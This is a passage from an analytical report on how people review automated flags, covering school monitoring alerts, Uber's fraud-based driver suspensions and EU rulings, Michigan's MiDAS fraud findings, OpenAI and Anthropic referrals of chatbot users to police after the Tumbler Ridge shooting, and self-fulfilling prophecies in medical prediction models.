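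Each party has an incentive to rely on another's judgment. Gaggle's reviewers can forward a doubtful message because the school knows the student. The school can take the alert more seriously because Gaggle advertises that trained professionals have reviewed it. The police can act because a school official called them, and they are in much the same position when an AI company refers a user's conversation to them. Afterwards each party can reasonably blame another, as Patterson did in the Tennessee case.

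Officials can also describe a false alarm as a success. In Lawrence, a Gaggle alert led to a brief lockdown at a high school in December 2023 over a threat that did not exist, and the district announced that the system had "worked as intended". Baltimore County officials said much the same about Omnilert after police had pointed guns at Allen. Both systems may have worked as designed, but a school that evaluates only the software will miss mistakes in how people pass on its alerts.

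Cases can also be missed when an alert goes to a long list of people, because each may assume that someone else is dealing with it. Gaggle's rule that schools must return emergency calls guards against this, and so did Lawrence's practice of assigning each urgent alert to a particular staff member. Neither ensures that the person responsible has the time or training to judge the alert well.

Lawrence has since dropped the outside reviewers. The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle, but a new tool has taken its place* (2025) reports that the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a service that appears to use only AI, to save about $35,000 a year. McIntosh-Goldman claims that an AI-only system would send 40 times as many alerts as Gaggle does with its reviewers. Even if that is exaggerated to sell the product, district staff probably have more alerts to sort through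 themselves. The Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* reports that a district-level team was managing the alerts during the rollout.

The district did not announce the change, and student journalists had to fight for the records that would explain it. Nine current and former students had already sued over the monitoring. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the district to hand over the records and pay more than $113,000 in legal fees. A jury is due to hear the main case in January 2027.

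## Fraud flags on drivers and other workers

When a ride-hailing company's software flags a driver for fraud, it may block the driver's account before anyone has looked at the case. If reviewers then ignore the flag, the driver may stay blocked and lose income. An alert about a student, by contrast, usually has little effect until a school official acts on it. European courts and regulators have examined how Uber handled fraud flags on drivers, and Michigan has rechecked thousands of fraud findings against people who claimed unemployment benefits.

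### Uber's two reviewers

Uber told four drivers by message that it had closed their accounts for fraud. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud, and Uber said none of the accounts could be reopened. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, arguing that software had made the decisions.

Uber replied that its staff had made the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, a program called ERAF first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Under internal protocols, they had to consider facts beyond the software's output before confirming or ruling out fraud. Both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling in the case.

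In principle, this is a stronger safeguard than most of the reviews described so far, because either employee could stop the closure. The safeguard depends on both employees examining the case for themselves.

These flags are also hard to check without talking to the driver. Sterling's Reuters article *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems flagged drivers who seemed to take unnecessary detours to raise the fare, or to accept trips they didn't intend to complete. Location data can show that a driver took a longer route, but not whether the passenger asked for it or a road was closed.

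### What the appeal court looked for

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In a later case about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) sets out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way.

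Companies may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Because the rule covers only decisions made "solely" by automated means, an obvious way for companies to avoid it is to have an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

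The Amsterdam district court accepted that Uber's staff had played a real part, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding for three of the four drivers. Turner (2023), in a note published by a barristers' chambers, quotes the appeal court's conclusion that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

The court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done, but Uber provided very little. The company did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. The reviewers worked remotely from an office in Kraków, Poland, and TaxiPoint reports that Uber did not make clear how well qualified they were.

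WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber's process could start with a warning and a temporary block, but that the court had no examples or figures for cases where the risk team then spoke to the driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview with the driver before closing the account. The interview was undisputed, and the court thought it made human involvement plausible enough.

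An interview is only a rough sign that a reviewer examined the flag. One reviewer could interview a driver after deciding to follow the software, while another could spend an hour studying trip records without calling anyone. But an interview gives the reviewer information that the software did not have and leaves a record that a court can check.

The ruling is therefore weaker evidence about Uber's reviewers than the phrase "symbolic act" suggests. The court found that Uber had not shown meaningful review, but it did not find that employees never looked. It was also judging how Uber made the decisions, so the ruling does not establish that the software was wrong about the three drivers. Uber could have strengthened its case by showing how often reviewers cleared drivers whom the software had flagged, because a team that never clears anyone is either deferring to the software or working with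 a nearly perfect system.

The court also ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the decisions so they could check its accuracy. Uber had argued that this would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. That is a real concern with any fraud system, but the court held that it did not justify refusing the requests completely. Uber still did not fully comply for two drivers, and by October 2023 it owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023*. A driver who doesn't know which trips set off a flag can't explain them, so even a conscientious reviewer would have to judge the flag without the driver's explanation.

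### When a score counts as the decision

Uber both raised the flags and closed the accounts. Often, though, one company produces a score and another acts on it, and each can say the other is responsible. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores.

A woman whom the court calls OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

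The German court handling her case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On that basis, the Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

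A company that sells fraud scores to employers may therefore fall under Article 22 even if the employer's staff make the final decision. The ruling does not make such scores illegal. It left it to the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for SCHUFA.

The Court of Justice did not say how often a recipient must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. High agreement between scores and bank employees' decisions doesn't prove that the employees deferred to the scores. But the legal test may not require deference, since an applicant with a low score gets no loan whether or not the employee deferred.

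### Blocking the account before the review

The Amsterdam case was about permanent closures, which Uber said its staff always reviewed. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly because it found that between 2018 and 2022 software alone had temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, before any such review. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority on the case. Its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these blocks. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers.

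Uber told Reuters that the blocks were usually brief and that it did not permanently close accounts for fraud without human review. The authority also found that software had permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings, which Uber denies. Arguing that the fine was disproportionate, the company said it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, a figure that does not include drivers blocked over suspected fraud. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* notes that the company has stopped the violations.

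A company can have good reasons to act before a reviewer is available. If a driver is overcharging passengers on a Saturday night, more passengers will be overcharged if the company waits until Monday. But the driver suffers nearly all the harm from a false flag, and the company has little reason to hurry the review once it has blocked the account. How long the blocks lasted and what share of blocked drivers Uber later cleared would be better measures of the harm than whether a human eventually reviewed the case.

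The Dutch authority has also tried to define a real review. Its July 2025 guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. An earlier draft said reviewers must have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and must do so when warranted.

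Article 22 may become less strict. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, a company could let software alone make a decision even when a human could have made it.

### Michigan's two error rates

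The European cases include no measure of how many fraud flags were wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency has published such figures for its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The system compared what people reported earning while on benefits with what their employers reported. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS could issue fraud findings and impose penalties without human involvement.

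Northern Express describes how this happened to a woman named Martin, who worked part-time while claiming benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had earned each week. If she earned $100 one week and $300 the next, for example, she would have reported $200 for both, and neither figure would have matched her employer's. MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

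According to GovTech, Michigan charged penalties of up to four times the disputed amount, the highest rate in the country, and collected them from people's wages and tax refunds. GovTech also reports that officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they stopped the automatic findings.

The agency later rechecked two groups of cases. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports the figures for the fully automated findings, which come from a 2016 review with the US Department of Labor. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the figures for cases that the computer identified but staff had some part in.

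| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings rechecked | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings overturned | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share overturned | 93% | 47.5% |

The figures in the last column date from May 2017, when the agency had rechecked about half of the roughly 28,000 cases in that group, so the final rate may differ.

The error rate was half as high in cases with staff involvement, but staff may not have caused the difference. Cases were not assigned to staff at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. For instance, staff might have handled more of the cases in which the claimant had replied to the agency's questions, and those cases would have contained better evidence.

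The table also leaves out the flags that staff dismissed, because those never became fraud findings. Suppose that only 7 in every 100 flags were correct in both groups. Staff would have had to do excellent work for about half of their findings to be right, keeping the 7 true flags and throwing out about 87 of the 93 false ones.

Staff would also have had to go through more than 100,000 flags to produce those 14,454 findings, but the public count of MiDAS fraud cases for the whole period is 53,633. Unless that count omits a huge number of dismissed flags, the cases staff handled were probably stronger to begin with, and staff may have caught far fewer errors than the two rates suggest.

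The agency rechecked its own work, which could also have affected the gap, because its staff may have been more reluctant to overturn a colleague's finding than a computer's. If so, the true error rate for cases with staff involvement was higher than 47.5%.

The figures are much better evidence that staff involvement was not enough. In 72% of the reversed cases that involved staff, the agency had averaged the person's wages over a quarter. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Averaging the $7,800 over 13 weeks makes it look as if the person was earning $600 a week while claiming to be out of work. Even a careful employee would confirm the flag if they checked the claim against that average. To catch the error, they needed the wages for each week.

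In Allegheny County, by contrast, faulty scores misled child-protection workers less because the workers could also see the family's correct records. But "some staff involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to a single click, so the Michigan figures can't show how often staff had better information and failed to use it.

Michigan kept using MiDAS but now requires staff to make every fraud finding. By August 2017, the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million to people after reversing the fraud findings against them.

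### The Platform Work Directive and other workplaces

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules than Article 22 for companies such as ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms. It protects self-employed workers as well as employees, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, so a block that software imposes on its own would break the rule even if a reviewer lifted it an hour later.

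Platforms must also give human overseers the training and authority to override these systems, and may not punish them for doing so. That should help reviewers who fear trouble for clearing someone who turns out to be a fraudster. But a reviewer can still make a decision by accepting whatever the software suggests, so courts will probably have to ask for the same kind of evidence that Uber failed to provide in Amsterdam. A worker who asks for a review is entitled to a written reply within two weeks, which is a long time to go without pay.

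Outside platform work, some employers use dashboard cameras that flag drivers who seem distracted, and insider-risk software that flags staff who may be taking confidential data. There is little independent evidence on how managers and security teams respond to these flags. Vendors can count how many alerts their customers have closed, but these counts have the same weakness as hospitals' override logs.

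## Flagged ChatGPT conversations and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

AI companies also monitor the people who use their chatbots, and their reviewers can ban a user or report one to the police. In the best-documented case, OpenAI staff reviewed a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence in June 2025 and banned the account, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada.

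OpenAI's staff examined the flag, disagreed about what it meant, and partly acted on it.

### From the flag to the shooting

Over several days, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police, according to a letter that O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister about two weeks after the shooting.

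O'Leary did not mention any disagreement, but about a dozen employees debated the case, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

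Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) attributes it to the group of staff. British Columbia, which is suing the company, alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended a referral. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes this allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. If the allegation is true, the reviewers identified the danger but lacked the authority to act on it.

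After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it, and the company found the account only after the shooter's name became public. In a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. If many of those refusals came from the second account, the company had another chance to notice her.

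### Why OpenAI did not call the police

At the time, OpenAI referred users to the police only if they posed an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*. O'Leary described the decision differently, writing that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which is a narrower test because someone can be dangerous without having written down a plan. OpenAI later loosened its criteria so that users could be referred even if they never mentioned a target, a method or a time, which suggests that reviewers in June 2025 were looking for those details.

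The requirement that the risk be imminent may have been the bigger obstacle. The shooting came seven or eight months after the flag, so even someone who foresaw it could have said in June that it was not imminent. When a person becomes more dangerous slowly, the risk could fall short of imminent until just before an attack.

The rule therefore seems more at fault than any lack of care by the reviewers. A dozen people debated the account, which is far more scrutiny than most flags get, and some of them recognised the danger. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under its newer criteria, which suggests that a different rule would have changed the decision. But OpenAI said this after eight people had died, in a letter to a government that was demanding changes, so it is weak evidence of what reviewers would have done without knowing the outcome.

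Outsiders would need to read the June conversations to judge whether staff applied the old rule correctly. In the lawsuits over the shooting, OpenAI asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected that request on 3 December 2026 and allowed only narrow redactions. The parties still have to settle what happens to the complete logs.

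The reviewers also lacked information that the local police had. Officers had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. If some of those visits came before June 2025, a referral from OpenAI could have let the police consider the violent scenarios alongside what they already knew about the guns. Requiring the company to be confident before it refers anyone loses much of this benefit, though a looser rule would lead it to refer many more people with nothing worrying in their records.

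### What hindsight leaves out

The June decision looks plainly wrong after the shooting, but the number of other users who wrote similar things and never hurt anyone cannot be inferred from this one case. If 1,000 users a year described comparable scenarios and one of them carried out an attack, a reviewer who never referred any of them would be right 999 times.

That would not make it the right policy. The earlier rule for acting on a flag compared the benefit B of acting on a true one with the cost C of acting on a false one. A referral only helps if the police then prevent the attack, so B has to be multiplied by the chance q that they do:

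pqB > (1 − p)C.

If p is one in 1,000 and the police would prevent one attack in four, referring everyone is worthwhile when an attack is at least about 4,000 times as bad as a needless referral. A mass shooting could easily be that much worse than an awkward visit from a police officer. If p were one in 100,000 because there were more similar users, an attack would have to be about 400,000 times as bad, which is much harder to defend.

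Nobody outside OpenAI knows which figure is closer to the truth. The company may not know either, since it presumably seldom learns what happens to the people it bans. The harm from a false referral is also uncertain. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the distress that needless police involvement causes users and their families, but the consequences can go well beyond distress, as they did when the Tennessee schoolgirl was arrested over a joke.

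### What OpenAI changed

In the February letter, O'Leary said OpenAI had begun revising its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. Mental-health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds at which its automated systems raise flags.

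If the looser criteria were already in use before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned under the old ones. O'Leary does not mention OpenAI doing so. Rechecking the accounts would probably have taken little work, because staff had already read the conversations and could have started with the cases they had found hardest.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the current process. Trained reviewers read a flagged conversation in context, along with any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user, or escalate the case to a more detailed investigation that uses structured criteria. The company notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The wording of that threshold is the same as before, so the change is in what reviewers may count as evidence of such a risk. A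 user who is dangerous but unlikely to act for months could still fall below the threshold.

### More than 200 referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. It gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so it is unclear from the total whether the new criteria led to more referrals. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the announcement also omits which countries received the referrals and how many led to arrests or charges.

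Judging the change would take at least these figures:

| Missing figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Flags the software raised | How many users the system marks as possible dangers |
| Flags that people reviewed | How selective reviewers are, and how much time each flag could get |
| Referrals borne out | The precision of referrals |
| Violence by users whom reviewers flagged but did not refer | How many dangerous people the standard still misses |

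If reviewers made 200 referrals after reviewing 400 flags, they referred half of what they saw. If they reviewed 400,000, they referred one in 2,000, and the main worry would be whether anyone had time to read the conversations properly. If the police found a serious threat in 100 of the 200 cases, the referrals would be far more precise than most flags in hospitals or schools. If they found a serious threat in only four, 196 people would have come to the attention of the police for little reason.

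OpenAI would also have to define "borne out". An arrest is a poor measure, because officers may base it on the referral. Evidence that the police found independently, such as a weapon or threats sent to the victim, would be a better measure.

The company instead linked to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The man was released with an electronic tag on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he was detained around 20 June, too early for his case to be one of the third-quarter referrals. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators had less context than OpenAI's reviewers, who are supposed to look at the whole conversation.

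OpenAI plans to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any of the figures in the table. It does count other kinds of referral. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, it made 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026.

### How a better detector changes the work

Reviewers' work also depends on how many false flags reach them. OpenAI's November 2026 image classifier reportedly flags 48% fewer images while finding about as many abusive ones. Suppose the company previously flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive. It would now flag 520, about 100 of them abusive, so the share of flagged images that are abusive would rise from 10% to about 19%.

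Precision nearly doubles, whatever it was before. The figures also imply that at least 48% of the old flags were wrong, since the new classifier drops that many and loses hardly any of the abusive images. The same reviewers could spend almost twice as long on each flag, unless the company cuts their number in proportion. The figures don't show how many abusive images both versions miss.

Better detection would have made less difference to the June 2025 decision, because the software had already flagged the right account. A reviewer can usually tell whether an image is abusive by looking at it, but reading a violent scenario more slowly may not reveal whether the writer intends to carry it out.

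### The Florida referral

In May 2026, police in Florida arrested a 25-year-old financial analyst after a referral from OpenAI. His girlfriend had ended their relationship in March, and he kept calling and texting her from temporary numbers after she tried to block him. He told ChatGPT that he planned to kill her by the end of the month. He described waiting with flowers in the car park of her gym, and shooting her and then himself if she refused to take him back.

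The automated system flagged the messages, and OpenAI reported them to the FBI after human review. The FBI passed them to the county sheriff about six days before the arrest. Detectives compared the chat logs with texts the man had sent the woman and concluded the threat was credible. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking, and received eight years' probation with a ban on contacting her or having a gun. These details come from Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* ("The first person arrested after AI called the police", 2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post.

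This is a good example of how a referral can work. The detectives had their own evidence to check it against, and the woman apparently did not know about the threats. Nobody can know whether the man would have attacked her. His lawyer said he had no criminal record and did not own a gun.

But the case is weak evidence for the looser criteria. The man named a target, a method and a time, so he would probably have met the old standard too. The looser criteria matter most for users who leave those details out, so a fair test would be based on what police found in those cases.

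### Whether monitoring deters people from seeking help

Huxiu also raises the objection that people who talk through a crisis with a chatbot may stop being honest if they think a reviewer is reading. Someone with violent thoughts might then hide them and never hear a suggestion to get help. OpenAI, citing users' privacy, does not report them to the police for suicidal thoughts, which limits this risk. But a person who is both suicidal and angry at someone else may not know which rule applies.

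The objection is plausible, but there are no figures on how many people hold back for this reason. It also matters for public safety, because monitoring only works while dangerous people keep talking to the chatbot. The Florida man wrote to ChatGPT for two months. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar disliked the chatbot's more cautious answers, said she would switch to another AI model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If referrals become common and well known, the people with the most to hide may be the first to move to an unmonitored service.

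### Referrals by Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, made two referrals within about six weeks in 2026. In August, a user in San Francisco claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the police four days later and banned him. He said he had been joking, and by early September he had not been arrested or charged.

In the other case, a Florida woman told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, and the next night she told it that she had a new gun. Software flagged the messages, a human team read them, and deputies arrested her after the company made a report. She said she used Claude as a diary.

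Neither explanation shows that the threat was empty, since someone who meant it might say the same. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) doesn't object to either referral but complains that Anthropic has not published a threshold for contacting the police or said who decides or how quickly. Four days seems a slow response to a threat to kill the company's own staff, although it is unclear when a reviewer first saw it.

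### Canada's legal response

In June 2026, the Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would require chatbot companies to take measures "to ensure intervention in crisis situations". Those situations include violence as well as suicide and self-harm, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Much of the detail would come later. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* explains that the bill provides for regulations on emergencies, and that a new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police.

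Parliament has not passed the bill. In early December, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. By contrast, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in the Epoch Times, argues that the bill's vague duties and large fines will push companies to monitor more conversations and pass more of them to the police.

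The courts may settle some of this first. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, seeking damages and an order to change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. Survivors and victims' families are also suing. On 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it has no legal duty to warn the police.

OpenAI contrasted itself with a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. Therapists' duty in that situation goes back to a 1970s California case in which a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and later killed her. The state's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a potential victim, even if that means breaking confidentiality. Extending this duty to chatbot companies would clearly cover a case like the Florida one, but it might not cover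 Tumbler Ridge, because neither O'Leary nor the Journal describes a named target in the June messages.

A ruling against OpenAI would probably lead AI companies to refer more people to the police. Altman has publicly apologised for not alerting the police about Van Rootselaar, and the company now faces dozens of claims over that decision. A person who gets a needless police visit may never learn which company made the referral, and has much less chance of holding it accountable.

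## When a flag changes the outcome it predicts

If OpenAI reports a user to the police and no attack follows, the police may have prevented one, or the user may never have been dangerous. Most of the flags described so far have the same problem. Once a reviewer acts on a flag, the outcome depends partly on that action, so it no longer shows clearly whether the flag was right.

A flag can change the outcome it predicts in three ways. A reviewer may withhold help because the flag makes the case look hopeless, which makes the bad outcome more likely. A reviewer may step in and prevent the bad outcome. Or the reviewer's response may count as the outcome, as when a model predicts transfers to intensive care and staff transfer a patient because of its warning.

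A prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes the outcome it predicts more likely, and self-negating if it makes that outcome less likely. According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a prediction can fulfil itself only if someone finds it credible enough to use and how they use it affects the outcome. A flag that every reviewer ignores therefore can't change the outcome. The risk is greatest when reviewers defer to flags, because a wrong flag then affects treatment as much as a right one.

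### A worked example

Suppose a model flags 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients as likely to die. With full care, 60 of the 100 would die, along with 90 of the other 900. The flag's precision is therefore 60%. Its sensitivity is 40%, because it marks 60 of the 150 patients who die.

If doctors conclude that the flagged patients are beyond help and withdraw care, 90 of them might die instead of 60. If the flag brings extra care that works, only 30 might die. Or the flag might not change who survives, but lead staff to move 20 flagged patients who would have lived anyway to intensive care. If the hospital counts a transfer as a correct prediction, the model's count of correct predictions then rises by 20.

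| | Total deaths | Precision | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full care, nobody sees the flags | 150 | 60% | 40% | 0.68 |
| Doctors withdraw care | 180 | 90% | 50% | 0.74 |
| Extra care works | 120 | 30% | 25% | 0.59 |
| Transfers count as the outcome | 150 | 80% | 47% | 0.72 |

Each patient here either has a flag or doesn't, so the AUROC, the measure used earlier for sepsis models, counts a tie between two patients as half a correct ranking. The model scores best on all three accuracy measures when it leads to 30 extra deaths and worst when it saves 30 lives.

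Of the 90 patients who died after doctors withdrew care, 60 would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prediction "transformative" if it changes the outcome and "operative" if it changes only how the outcome comes about. The hospital can't tell from its records which patients would have died anyway, because every file contains a poor prognosis, a decision to stop treatment and a death.

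An error of this kind can persist for years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. People who have had stem-cell transplants fall below that threshold. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it.

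### When better accuracy is a sign of harm

The result in this example can also occur with other numbers. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out the conditions under which a model harms patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give dying patients less radiotherapy to spare them side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who should live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. They now die sooner, as the model predicted, so it separates the two groups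 better than before.

The proof makes some strong assumptions. There are only two groups of patients, such as those with fast and slow tumours. Before the model arrived, doctors treated everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment therefore changes, so any change in the AUROC must come from that group. This makes it possible to work out whether the model did harm:

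| Before the model | With the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |
| No one treated | Only low-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Benefit | Harm |
| No one treated | Only high-risk patients treated | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy case is in the top row. The third row shows that self-negating predictions can be harmful too. If police in Spain protect a woman less because her risk was rated low, and her partner then attacks her, the rating has helped cause the attack that makes it wrong.

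Few real hospitals meet these assumptions, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others before they have a model. The table is unreliable where doctors already do this. van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations in which harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, sometimes while the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. The simulations show that the problem is realistic, but not how often it happens.

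A model is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the patients it gives a 60% risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated on the old data and stays calibrated once doctors use it, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference. A useful model should therefore become miscalibrated. In the worked example, a model that gave the flagged patients a 60% risk would be miscalibrated whether 90 or 30 of them died.

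Calibration can therefore reveal harm that the AUROC misses, but only if someone asks why the predictions were wrong. Successful treatment after an alert makes the alert look false, so a hospital might otherwise retire a model that was helping patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest this effect as one possible explanation for a widely used sepsis model's poor performance in a 2021 evaluation.

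### Retraining on the results

Developers often respond to miscalibration by retraining the model on recent data. This can conceal the harm. Suppose that doctors in the worked example reduce care gradually as the predicted risk p rises, so that the share of flagged patients who die is

0.6 + 0.3p.

Among the flagged patients, 60% die with full care and 90% die with none. A model trained on the old records predicts 60%, doctors cut back on care, and 78% die. After retraining, the model predicts 78%, doctors cut back further, and 83% die. With repeated retraining, the predicted and actual death rates both settle at about 86%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, even though 26 of every 100 flagged patients die when full care would have saved them.

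Computer scientists use the term performative prediction for predictions that change the outcomes they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, its use changes the population, and the model must then work on the changed population. Long before this work, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so make itself wrong, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. Later scholars replied that at least one forecast must match the result it causes if the result changes smoothly with the forecast.

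Flags with a threshold can break that condition. Suppose staff give extra care whenever the predicted risk is above 50%, and this cuts deaths from 60% to 30%. If the model predicts a risk above 50%, patients get extra care and 30% die. If it predicts a lower risk, they get no extra care and 60% die. No prediction is correct. A prediction of 60% leads to fewer deaths than a prediction of 30%, but it is twice the actual death rate.

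*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that developers can efficiently find predictions that influence outcomes and still pass strict tests of validity. It adds that such predictions "are not always desirable", as in the case where deaths settle at 86%.

### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

The most serious real example is the care of people who remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Doctors examine reflexes and brain activity to judge whether the patient is likely to wake up, and if the outlook is poor, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. Doctors usually make these predictions from tests they ordered, not from unrequested flags, but researchers have tried harder here than in any other field to find out whether predictions cause their own outcomes.

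*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* illustrates the problem with an imagined 62-year-old patient called Hans. Tests suggest severe brain damage, his family agrees to stop treatment, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable. But if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, because stopping treatment would have led to his death either way. Doctors who develop their judgement through experience will remember him as a case they got right.

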